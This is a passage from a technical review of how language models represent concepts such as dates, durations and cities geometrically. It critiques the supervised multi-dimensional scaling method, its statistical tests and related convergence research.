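The test needs held-out data. An activation in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, has 3,072 entries, and the fits use at most 500 activations. With more coordinates than points, some linear map can send the activations to almost any arrangement, including a circle with the dates in scrambled order. Every shape would then have a stress near zero on the data used to fit it, whatever the model represents. A map that only memorised its training points will fit activations from new prompts badly.

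The new prompts don't necessarily contain new dates, though, because the folds divide the prompts without keeping those about the same date together. If the dates are evenly spread, 450 training prompts will include about 70% of the dates that appear in the other 50. A stricter test would leave out whole stretches of the calendar, such as every date in May, and check whether those dates fall between April and June.

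### Four points on a circle

To illustrate the scores, suppose there are four activations, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, with labels 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They lie exactly on a circle in the order of their labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set $\alpha$ to zero and measure the stress on the same four points.

For the circle, the ideal distance is $2\sin(\pi/4) = 1.41$ between neighbours and 2 between opposite points. Scaling recovers the square, the regression only rotates it into place, and the stress is 0.

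For clusters, all six distances should be 1, so the ideal points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The activations lie in a plane, and a linear map cannot turn points in a plane into a tetrahedron. The best least-squares fit is a smaller square, with opposite corners at the required distance of 1 but neighbouring corners only 0.71 apart.

For the line, the ideal points are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. The regression gives $W = (-0.25, -0.25)$, which projects the square onto a line parallel to two of its sides. The points labelled 0 and 0.25 both land at −0.25, and the other two land at 0.25.

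| Labels | Circle: ideal → fitted | Clusters: ideal → fitted | Line: ideal → fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 1 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 1 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 1 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0 |
| 0 and 0.75 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 1 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.5 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
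| **Stress** | **0** | **0.057** | **0.20** |

The order is right, but clusters fit surprisingly well for data that form a perfect circle. Four of their distances are each 29% too short, a squared error of 0.086, and averaging in the two correct distances lowers the stress to 0.057. The semicircle is also close, at 0.075. On the real calendar task, the best-fitting shape has a stress of between 0.04 and 0.12, depending on the model, so noise alone contributes about as much stress as the gap between a circle and clusters in this example.

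The regression in step 4 also affects these numbers. When a shape can't fit exactly, least squares pulls the points towards their centre, which makes the fitted distances too short. Minimising the original loss $\mathcal{L}$ would give a somewhat larger square for the clusters and a stress of only about 0.030. The regression therefore overstates the stress of wrong shapes, which makes the shapes easier to tell apart.

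The spacing of the labels also matters. On the circle, 0 and 1 are the same point, so Tiblias and colleagues put 31 December on top of 1 January. This error is negligible with 365 dates, but not with four labels. If the four activations were labelled 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the first and last would have to coincide on the circle, and its stress would rise from 0 to 0.107. Clusters would then score better than the circle, even though the activations form a perfect circle. Numbering twelve months in steps of 1/12, from 0 to 11/12, avoids this error.

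### Why rival shapes get similar scores

Some of the seven shapes nearly contain one another. For example, if points are spread evenly along a noiseless semicircle, their horizontal position is $\cos(\pi y)$, which is nearly linear in $y$ over most of its range. A regression from the semicircle to the line therefore leaves a stress of only $1 - 96/\pi^4$, or about 0.014. Conversely, points on an exact straight line give the semicircle a stress of about 0.017. Choosing between the two reliably requires either activations with very little noise or a great many of them.

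A more serious difficulty is that the linear map $W$ may stretch some directions, shrink others and discard most of them. Four activations at $(3,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ lie on a long ellipse, but the map squeezes it into a circle and the stress is again 0. A coil such as $(\cos 2\pi y, \sin 2\pi y, y)$ fits a circle perfectly if $W$ discards the third coordinate, and a line perfectly if $W$ keeps only the third. Low stress for a circle thus means that the activations have a circular projection. They may also have a good deal of other structure, which SMDS ignores by design. Tiblias and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of their method as isolating subspaces in which the representation has a given geometry.

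The extreme case is a simplex, such as four groups of activations at the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear map can move those corners to any four points, so a square, a line and a set of equally spaced clusters all fit perfectly. In a high-dimensional space, a few arbitrary groups nearly always form a simplex, so SMDS has little power to tell shapes apart when a concept has only a few values.

In the season task, for example, the question asks who did something in a given season, and the label takes only four values. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, clusters score 6.85, the semicircle 6.55, the circle 6.52 and the line 6.31. The differences are much smaller when these scores are converted back to stress, where all four values lie between 0.001 and 0.002. All four shapes fit almost perfectly, so the ranking probably depends on small differences in noise.

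The discrete circle is the exception on this task, with a score of around 3 in every model. Its score would be poor for any model, because no four points in any space can match the distances it requires. With the seasons numbered 0 to 3, neighbours must be 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. A season that is exactly 1 from each of two opposite seasons must lie at their midpoint. The remaining season must lie there too, yet it should be 2 away from the first. Scaling produces a square instead, whose stress is 0.057 even if the activations are perfect. That corresponds to a score of 2.86, and the seven models in the bootstrap comparison scored between 2.83 and 3.05.

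The method fails when there are only two labels, because any rule can place two groups at any distance from each other. Another version of the calendar task asks who did something in a cold or a warm month. In each of the seven models, six of the seven shapes have the same score on this task to three decimal places. The circle scores zero, presumably because the two labels are 0 and 1, which it treats as the same point. Tiblias and colleagues regard these scores as unreliable and recommend simpler probes for features with two values.

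### What the method needs, and how it differs from PCA and its relatives

SMDS requires only a table of activations and a list of labels. It doesn't use the model's weights or gradients, or a trained dictionary like an SAE's, which has to be learned separately for each model. The ideal points depend only on the labels, so one can fit the same circle to a model with 2,000 dimensions and to another with 8,000 and compare the scores. Each fit also takes little compute, since it consists of one eigendecomposition and one regression. Tiblias and colleagues report more than sixty thousand fits.

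Each of the older linear methods looks for a fixed kind of structure. PCA, which ignores labels, would return the square in the four-point example unchanged, but only because nothing else in those activations varies.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels only as categories. It finds directions along which the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Swapping the names of two months, such as March and August, would not change these directions, so LDA is not biased toward calendar order.

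Partial least squares (PLS) treats labels as numbers and finds directions along which the activations vary with them. Given the four raw labels, PLS finds the same direction as the regression for the line, then stops because the remaining variation in the labels is uncorrelated with both coordinates. It would find the circle if the analyst first replaced each label $y$ with $(\cos 2\pi y, \sin 2\pi y)$, but that replacement already builds the circle into the labels.

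The main step in SMDS is supplying the shape. Once the ideal points exist, the rest is a linear probe, and Tiblias and colleagues note that others, including Engels and colleagues, had already used circular probes of this kind. Unlike a probe alone, SMDS lets one describe a shape by its distances, without working out coordinates, and compare all the shapes on a common measure, the stress. While ordinary multi-dimensional scaling maps the activations from the distances between them, without labels, SMDS draws its map from the labels and then tests whether the activations can match it.

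UKP Lab, Tiblias's research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a free software package that implements the method, called *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The package adds spheres, cylinders, spirals, tori, Klein bottles, hierarchies and other shapes to the list of candidates. Users can also supply the ideal points, which makes the scaling step unnecessary. Some shapes, such as a chain, fix only part of the distances, so the package uses a slower numerical search for them instead of the closed formula.

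### Choosing a winner

Because the stress scores are close together, Tiblias and colleagues call a shape preferential only if it has the best average score and differs significantly from every alternative. They test this in two stages.

The first stage is cross-validation. They divide the activations into ten parts, fit $W$ on nine, score it on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. Five repetitions with different divisions give 50 scores per shape. A Friedman test then ranks the seven shapes within each of the 50 rounds and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. If they do, a Nemenyi test compares the shapes pair by pair. Two of them count as different if their average ranks are at least

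$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $k$ is the number of shapes, $N$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is a constant, 2.95 for seven shapes at the usual 5% level. With 50 rounds the threshold is 1.27 ranks.

At this stage, the top-ranked shape on most tasks was not significantly better than those ranked second to fourth, but it was significantly better than the rest. On three tasks, including the one about durations, it was significantly better than all but the second and third.

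To break the ties, they ran 500 rounds of bootstrapping. Each round drew a new training set from the original activations with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and about 37% didn't appear at all. The omitted prompts served as the test set. The same two statistical tests then gave a clear winner on every task except the one with two labels. They left the 70-billion-parameter Llama model out of this stage because it required too much computation.

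The 500 rounds provide weaker evidence than independent rounds would, because they all reuse the same few hundred activations. Any two training sets share about 40% of the original prompts, yet both tests treat the rounds as if each used new prompts. The threshold is 0.40 ranks at 500 rounds and would fall to 0.04 at 50,000. With enough resampling, any difference that is even slightly consistent will therefore become significant, even without new prompts.

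The reported error margins have the same weakness. For calendar dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle averages 2.268 and the discrete circle 2.211, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005. The gap of 0.057 is about nine times its apparent margin of error. But these standard errors describe only the precision of the average over 500 bootstrap rounds, and adding rounds shrinks them. In a bootstrap, the spread between individual rounds estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. Here that spread is about 22 times larger than the standard errors, or roughly 0.1, which exceeds the gap.

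That comparison slightly understates the evidence for the circle, because the circle and the discrete circle are scored on the same resampled prompts in each round, so their scores probably rise and fall together. The spread of the difference between their scores would be most informative, or the share of rounds in which the circle scores better. If the circle scores better in 499 of 500 rounds, the result is stable for these prompts. If it scores better in 360 and the discrete circle is narrowly ahead in the other 140, the result is less stable, but the difference would still be significant in the tests.

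Even a perfectly stable ranking would apply only to one set of prompt templates. Models or independently written datasets are better units for generalising. With the seven models in the bootstrap stage as the rounds, $N = 7$ and two shapes' average ranks must differ by at least 3.4 for the difference to be significant. A shape that came first in all seven would then differ significantly only from shapes with an average rank of 4.4 or worse, so the test couldn't separate it from a consistent runner-up. Seven also overstates the number of independent models, because three are earlier versions of three others, before instruction tuning. Agreement across model families is therefore better evidence than the small $p$-values from resampling, but there are too few families to test strictly whether first place differs from second.

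Some selection also happens before the tests begin, because Tiblias and colleagues search every layer and display the one with the best score. Picking a layer for its low held-out stress and then reporting that same stress makes the fit look slightly better than it is. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids this bias. The bias affects all seven shapes, so it changes how well the winning shape seems to fit more than it changes which shape wins.

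### Clusters with too many labels

At most $m+1$ points can be equally far apart in $m$ dimensions. With the standard setting of $m = 3$, the cluster shape can fit four seasons perfectly but not 365 dates, which would need 364 dimensions. Step 3 discards the other dimensions before the activations enter the calculation. When the labels are equally common, a simplex with 365 corners has 364 equal eigenvalues, and keeping three of them preserves less than 1% of the total squared distance.

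The scores are consistent with this. On calendar dates, clusters score between 0.46 and 0.59 in the bootstrap comparison, far below any other shape, but on the season task they rank first. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they vary $m$ from 2 to 10. The scores of nearly all shapes stay about the same as $m$ changes, but the score for clusters does not. They write that the stress for clusters increases with $m$, which seems to be a mistake. Their explanation is that each added dimension has room for one more cluster, which implies that stress should fall. The plot also shows clusters rising on a scale whose positive values only make sense as $-\log S$, so the rise means lower stress.

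They keep $m = 3$ because it is the smallest setting that can represent every candidate when there are four labels, and because using a single setting makes comparisons consistent. This is reasonable for the season task. On the date task, however, it guarantees that clusters will lose to the circle, so that result isn't evidence about the model.

The rule for clusters is also odd for dates, because it treats every day of the year as its own category, and few people would propose that the model keeps 365 unrelated clusters. A more plausible alternative to a smooth circle is a ring of twelve clusters, one for each month, especially since the activation often comes from the token that names the month. None of the seven rules describes this arrangement, and the circle rule would fit it well. If all the dates in a month sat on a single point in the middle of that month's arc, the circle's stress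 would be only about 0.01, well below 0.04, the lowest stress for the real activations. Activations that represent the month and ignore the day could therefore still get a good score for the circle.

### Shapes that are not on the list

One shape always ranks first, even if none fits well. The introductory example on the package's page fits clusters to random numbers with random labels, and the package's search function would still put a "best matching shape" in the top row of its table if given the same data. A low rank can rule a shape out, but a high rank only means that the other candidates did worse. To judge a shape's fit in absolute terms, one needs to know what stress the same shape would have if the labels meant nothing. Tiblias and colleagues also refit their shapes to shuffled labels for this purpose.

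SMDS tests hypotheses and doesn't discover new ones, and its results depend on the quality and breadth of the list of candidate shapes. A longer list helps only up to a point, because each added shape is another chance for something to fit by luck, and flexible shapes such as a torus or a spiral can approximate many simpler ones. The package makes it easy to try a dozen candidates and report one that ranked first by chance.

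When several shapes remain tied, Tiblias and colleagues suggest finding a measure that better distinguishes them, collecting larger and more varied datasets, or intervening on the activations to see which geometry the model's answers depend on. They also question whether there is one right shape, since a model might hold several arrangements of the same dates in different subspaces and use whichever the question requires. SMDS fits each shape separately, so it would find them all, but it would rank them as alternatives.

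## Which shapes were found, and do they hold across model families and sizes?

Tiblias and colleagues scored the seven candidate shapes on eight tasks in eight language models, and on most tasks the same shape ranked first in nearly all the models. A circle fits calendar dates and clock times best, a logarithmic line fits durations and frequencies, a semicircle fits events of the 20th century, and four clusters fit the seasons. They conclude that "all language models eventually converge to similar structures". Their scores support a weaker claim, because the same shape out of seven can fit two models best even if those models arrange the dates quite differently.

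### The questions and the models

All the tasks have the same format as the calendar task, with statements about three people and an unfinished sentence to be completed with one of their names.

| Concept | Example statement | What the ending asks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | took a bus on the 16th of January | who took a bus first | 1 January to 31 December |
| Duration | is starting a workshop lasting 1 day | whose workshop ends first | 1 day to 4 years |
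| Frequency | waters the plants every day | who does so more often | daily to every 6 years |
| Clock time | naps at 16:15 | who napped last, if it is now 19:37 | 00:00 to 23:59 |
| Event | was born on the day Pius X became Pope | who is the oldest | 1900 to 2000 |

The event prompts don't include a year, so the model has to recall, for example, that Pius X became Pope in 1903. Three further tasks reuse the statements about dates and clock times, but the questions are about categories: who did something in a given season, in a warm or cold month, or in a given part of the day.

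The date prompts vary more than those in earlier work. Pairs of them average 0.82 on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.96 for the month prompts that Engels and colleagues used. But the date prompts are all in English and are based on the Gregorian calendar and a northern climate in which December is cold.

Tiblias and colleagues tested three small models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Google's gemma-2-2b. They tested each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, which the developer trained further to follow instructions. They also tested the instruct versions of two larger Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To save memory, they rounded the weights of these two to 4 bits, so any differences between the small and large models could reflect numerical precision as well as size.

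### The winners and their margins

The table gives the bootstrap scores for the instruct models. Each cell contains the winner's score, then the runner-up and its score. The scores are $-\log S$, so higher is better.

| Task | Winner | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 2.268; discrete circle 2.211 | 2.210; semicircle 2.035 | 2.860; semicircle 2.736 | 2.605; semicircle 2.376 |
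| Clock times | Circle | 1.210; discrete circle 1.138 | 1.248; discrete circle 1.178 | 1.134; discrete circle 0.972 | 1.184; clusters 1.114 |
| Durations | Log line | 2.943; log semicircle 2.345 | 2.708; log semicircle 1.796 | 2.719; log semicircle 2.295 | 3.269; log semicircle 2.392 |
| Frequencies | Log line | 3.573; log semicircle 2.020 | 3.696; log semicircle 2.487 | 3.576; log semicircle 2.131 | 3.655; log semicircle 2.252 |
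| Events | Semicircle | 1.985; log semicircle 1.921 | 2.071; log semicircle 2.013 | 1.890; log semicircle 1.822 | 1.871; log semicircle 1.819 |
| Seasons | Clusters | 6.846; semicircle 6.550 | 6.421; semicircle 6.288 | 7.958; circle 7.793 | 6.847; semicircle 6.598 |
| Parts of the day | Clusters | 6.979; circle 6.937 | 6.539; circle 6.365 | 8.416; circle 8.250 | 7.036; circle 6.921 |

In every row, the same shape fits best in all four models, but its margin over the next-best shape varies a lot. Frequencies give the clearest result. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logarithmic line has a stress of 0.028, and the next-best shape has 0.133. For events in the same model, the two lowest stresses are 0.137 and 0.147. The circle fits clock times best, but still poorly, with a stress of about 0.30.

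Dates look less like a plain circle than the ranking suggests. If the activations lay exactly on a circle, with the dates spread evenly over the year, the circle would have a stress of 0 and the semicircle a stress of about 0.13. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle's stress is 0.110 and the semicircle's is 0.131. In the other three models the semicircle's stress is below 0.13, and in Qwen2.5-3B it is only 0.065, close to the circle's 0.057. A ring alone can't fit a semicircle that well, so the activations probably also vary along some direction in which the dates advance steadily from January to December. This would let a linear map extract either a closed ring or an open arc.

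A shortage of late dates would have a similar effect, and could arise because the correct answer is the earliest of three dates. If the three dates were independent, only one correct answer in 64 would fall in the last quarter of the year, leaving few points to show whether December lies next to January. In the sample prompts for this task, the three dates fall within a few weeks of each other, which would avoid the problem.

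### Durations and the spacing of the labels

AlquBoj and others found that language models compress numbers logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues later reported the same for lengths of time. They note that this superficially resembles the Weber–Fechner law, according to which people perceive magnitudes by ratio.

They also doubt their own result, because the durations in their prompts are spaced roughly logarithmically. Of the 38 durations, 22 are a month or shorter. On a linear scale from one day to four years, those 22 would all fall in the first 2%. Any model that clearly separates two days from two weeks will therefore fit a linear scale badly, whether or not it represents the logarithm of time.

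A simpler arrangement could produce the same scores: the model may only rank the durations and place them at equal steps. The durations are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps would look much like a logarithmic line, and no candidate on the list would distinguish the two. Durations spaced evenly in days would distinguish them, because equal steps would then match a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one.

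The words for the units could also produce the logarithmic line. "Days", "weeks", "months" and "years" are in order of length, so four groups of activations, one for each unit, would lie roughly along such a line. The list of durations includes two pairs of equal length, 7 days and 1 week, and 12 months and 1 year. If the activations for each pair landed on the same point, that would be good evidence that the model represents the length itself.

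### Cities and two-dimensional labels

SMDS also works with labels that have more than one coordinate. Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts that place three people in three cities and ask who lives closest to one of them. They took activations at the last token of that person's city and tested four shapes, using each city's latitude and longitude:

- a flat map, with latitude and longitude as ordinary coordinates
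- a cylinder, with longitude as the angle around it and latitude as the height
- a sphere, with distances measured straight through the globe
- distances along the Earth's surface, which no arrangement of points in ordinary three-dimensional space can match exactly

| Model | Flat | Cylinder | Surface distance | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
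| gemma-2-2b | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

The sphere ranks first in all three models, and the flat map ranks last. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier shown that a linear probe can recover a place's coordinates from activations, but they looked only at a flat projection. The gap between sphere and cylinder is informative because both wrap around the Pacific and differ mainly at high latitudes. For example, Helsinki and Anchorage, both near 60 degrees north, are almost a full diameter apart on the cylinder but only about half a diameter apart on the sphere.

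The models answered between 49% and 55% of these questions correctly, about what one would get by guessing between the two people the question doesn't name. So a model can contain a spherical arrangement of cities without using it to compare distances, at least when the questions are worded this way.

The duration prompts also have two quantities each, a length and a starting date. When Tiblias and colleagues gave SMDS both, it recovered a surface with one axis following the length and the other the day of the year. The scores were 2.173 in Llama-3.2-3B, 2.585 in Qwen2.5-3B and 2.595 in gemma-2-2b, against about 0.5 with shuffled labels. The difference has a $p$-value of 0.031 (1/32) in every model. This is the lowest value such a test can give with five pairs of scores, so the real labels probably scored higher in all five pairs for each model.

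The surface exists, but its shape remains open. Only the straight-line rule accepts two-dimensional labels, so no other shape was tested against it. With length alone as the label, the straight line fit the same prompts clearly worse than the logarithmic line. Since dates fit a circle, a natural alternative is a cylinder with length along its axis and the date around it. The axes of the published plot suggest that the labels were in plain days. If so, lengths of up to four years dominate the distances, and the score is a poor measure of how well the date axis fits.

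### Larger models, base models and other exceptions

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was tested only with cross-validation, and its scores aren't comparable with those in the bootstrap table. On each of the seven tasks in the table, its top-ranked shape is the one that usually ranks first in the other models. However, the bootstrap that broke ties between top-ranked shapes in the other models wasn't run on this one, so agreement at the largest size has less support than agreement among the small models.

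Larger models don't consistently have cleaner shapes. In cross-validation, the circle's score for dates is 2.50, 2.48 and 2.91 in models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, while the clusters' score for seasons falls from 7.03 to 6.63 to 6.05. Rounding the larger models to 4 bits may have added noise, so these numbers can't isolate the effect of size. Differences between families are at least as large. The circle of dates has a stress of 0.038 in Qwen2.5-3B, less than half the 0.082 in Llama-3.2-3B.

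Excluding the question about warm and cold months, cross-validation covers seven tasks in eight models, and the usual winner came first in 52 of these 56 cases. In the bootstrap, it came first in 47 of 49. Two of the four exceptions in cross-validation are minor. The discrete circle came first for dates in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, and the semicircle came first for clock times in the instruct version of gemma-2-2b, but the circle came first for both in the bootstrap.

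The other exceptions concern historical events in two base models, where the winner changes with each analysis:

| Base model | Cross-validation | Bootstrap | Scores in the plots of base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Discrete circle | Circle | Clusters |
| gemma-2-2b | Log line | Circle | Discrete circle |

This looks like a shortage of data rather than a different geometry. Tiblias and colleagues kept only the prompts that a model answered correctly, aiming for at least 500. Both base models answered 1% of the event questions correctly, which would leave about 20 of 2,000 prompts. The cross-validation standard errors are also several times larger than usual. It would be fairer to treat the result for these two models as missing than as evidence against the semicircle.

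In the published scores, the logarithmic line ranks first for durations and frequencies in all three base models, in both cross-validation and the bootstrap. An appendix also lists these two tasks among those where base models differ from their instruct versions, but the scores don't support that. The appendix describes the rings of dates as tighter in instruct models than in base models. That is true of Llama and Qwen, but gemma's base version fits the circle better than its instruct version, scoring 3.142 against 2.969 in cross-validation. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to change which shape fits best or reliably improve the fit.

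The question about warm and cold months has only two labels, which can't distinguish between the shapes, so the best-scoring shape in cross-validation is arbitrary. Clusters score best in four models, the logarithmic semicircle in three and the logarithmic line in one.

Tiblias and colleagues found that clock times form a clear circle at the last token of the stated time. A time such as 16:15 takes three tokens, and the last one contains only the minutes, so attention must have brought in the hour from an earlier token. But at the last token of the prompt, the circle is barely visible. In Qwen2.5-3B, shuffling the labels lowers the circle's score only from 1.04 to 0.98, whereas for dates it lowers the score by about 2.

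They suggest that the two times in these prompts, the time of the action and the current time, may interfere with each other, or that this token doesn't hold the relevant information. The question might also explain the failure. To find who napped last, the model must compute how long before 19:37 each person napped, and activations ordered by that interval wouldn't form a circle in clock order, because the current time changes from prompt to prompt. Fitting the shapes again with elapsed time as the label would test this.

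### Same winner, different geometry

If each model's best-fitting shape were chosen at random from the seven, all four models would match on a given task about 0.3% of the time, so luck doesn't explain their agreement on task after task. But some of the agreement comes from how the tasks and rules interact, regardless of the model. With three dimensions, the cluster rule can't fit 365 dates. The discrete circle can't fit four seasons, and the straight line is at a disadvantage for any model that separates short durations. Most tasks have only two or three plausible shapes, and these are the same for all the models.

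SMDS fits a separate linear map to each model, so models with the same reported shape can differ in further ways. One model could have a round ring of dates that accounts for much of the variation in its activations, and another a long, narrow ellipse that accounts for very little. SMDS would report a circle for both. It also uses each model's best layer, so the two rings could come from different stages of the computation.

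One could compare two models directly, without candidate shapes, by averaging the activations for each date in each model, computing the distances between all pairs of dates, and checking how closely the two tables of distances agree. Departures from a perfect circle would be the most informative part. A shared irregularity, such as the summer months bunching together in both Llama and Qwen, would be much better evidence of a common geometry than the same candidate shape ranking first in both.

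The evidence for a ring of some kind is still fairly broad. Engels and colleagues earlier found months in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoder dictionaries instead of a circle chosen in advance. With Llama, Qwen and Gemma, that makes five model families and two quite different methods. However, all eight models in the SMDS study are open-weight and date from 2024.

### Number tokens in larger and newer models

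Numbers have been tested on a wider range of systems. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for repeating patterns in the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. To measure how strongly the embeddings repeat with period $T$, they weight each embedding $e(n)$ by waves that repeat every $T$ numbers and add up the results. For $N$ embeddings, the strength is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n)\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n)\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

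This calculation is part of a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. A spike at $T = 10$ means the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, as a pattern based on the last digit would.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in every system examined, including Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They also appear in non-transformer models such as Mamba and in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these spikes, without any model.

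A bare list of frequencies also passes this test, so a spike can't show that a model represents the last digit in a usable way. Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, which for $T = 10$ is the last digit. They report Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

Several architectures of about 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The transformer reached a $\kappa$ of 96% for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85% for identifying the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance on both, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

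A simple case of their proof shows how this can happen. Each number's position on a line is its last digit plus the number formed by the digits before it, so 347 is at 34 + 7 = 41. The positions rise for ten numbers, drop back and rise again, which produces a strong spike at period 10. But 356 and 410 are also at 41, so the last digit can't be determined from the position. A spike requires only that the average position differs between last digits, while a probe can recover the digit only if those differences are large compared with the spread within each group.

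A circle of dates can likewise be a real pattern in the averages but too faint, compared with everything else in the activations, to identify a single date. Fu and colleagues suggest testing whether weekdays and months also show spikes without usable structure.

Large pretrained models pass the stricter test for some remainders but not for others. The table gives $\kappa$ in percent for five of the eight probed.

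| Model | Parameters | Odd or even | Remainder by 3 | Remainder by 7 | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 73.7 | −10.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

A number's last digit is equally readable in a model from 2019 and in one more than five thousand times its size, but the remainder after division by 7 is readable only in DeepSeek-V3, the largest model. Whether number representations are the same at every size therefore depends on which property one checks.

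These results concern input embeddings. To study activations, Fu and colleagues probed a middle layer at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. In seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was at least 98% for the last digit and close to zero for the remainder after division by 7. This doesn't show that the last digits form a ring, because a linear probe could separate the ten digits just as easily if they were at the corners of a simplex.

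In controlled experiments, they also identified causes of disagreement. When they added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added to its input instead of replacing it, $\kappa$ for the last digit rose from chance to 39%. When they trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token, the patterns in the embeddings changed with the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and even with the random seed. The same architecture and data can therefore produce different geometries if the task doesn't favour one.

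### Do all models converge on one representation?

Tiblias and colleagues present their results as support for the much broader *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). In that paper, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, regardless of architecture, training data or input type (text or images). Their evidence was that more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar.

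The result depends on how one measures agreement. One measure is neighbour overlap, which lists the nearest neighbours of each input in two models and counts how many the lists share. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all the inputs at once. For each model, one makes a table $B$ of the dot products between all pairs of activations, measured from their common centre, and computes

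$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle B_1, B_2\rangle}{\lVert B_1\rVert\,\lVert B_2\rVert}$$

This is the cosine between the two tables. It equals 1 if the two sets of points match after a rotation and a change of scale.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that such scores rise with a model's width and depth even when nothing else improves. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the score that unrelated representations would get. After the correction, the convergence seen with global measures largely disappeared. Models still overlapped in which inputs were neighbours, but did not agree on the distances between them. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists CKA among the measures whose trend with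 model size mostly vanished.

This correction has itself been criticized. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting for this bias can by itself remove the growth of CKA with size, and that global convergence is therefore still an open question. SMDS also keeps the best-scoring layer, so the same bias could inflate the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has many more layers than the 3-billion one.

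Shared architecture could also explain some of the agreement between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. A high CKA therefore doesn't prove that models learned the same thing, or anything at all. The paper attributes the agreement that survives training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Its results don't establish that cause, because training could erase the similarity between random networks and build a new one.

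*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge overwhelming, but concedes that the measures are inconsistent and that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between two representations to ignore. A small sample of points can match almost trivially if any linear map is allowed, while models with different widths and vocabularies will generally fail to match if only rotations are allowed.

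SMDS lies between these extremes. It allows any linear map from activations to a shape, but it tests the map on new prompts, which rules out trivial matches on the training data. If models have in common only which months are neighbours, each places February between January and March, but one may have a round ring, another a flattened ring and a third a horseshoe whose ends nearly meet. SMDS could still rank the circle first in all three.

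## Could the shape come from the method, or from a related concept?

A linear map can draw a circle from activations that don't form one, and it can do so even on new prompts. Suppose a model gives each weekday its own perpendicular direction, so that Monday is $e_1 = (1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, Tuesday is $e_2 = (0,1,0,0,0,0,0)$ and so on. These seven points are the corners of a simplex, an arrangement with no calendar order. Now multiply each point by the matrix

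$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\frac{2\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{4\pi}{7} & \cdots & \cos\frac{12\pi}{7} \\ 0 & \sin\frac{2\pi}{7} & \sin\frac{4\pi}{7} & \cdots & \sin\frac{12\pi}{7} \end{pmatrix}$$

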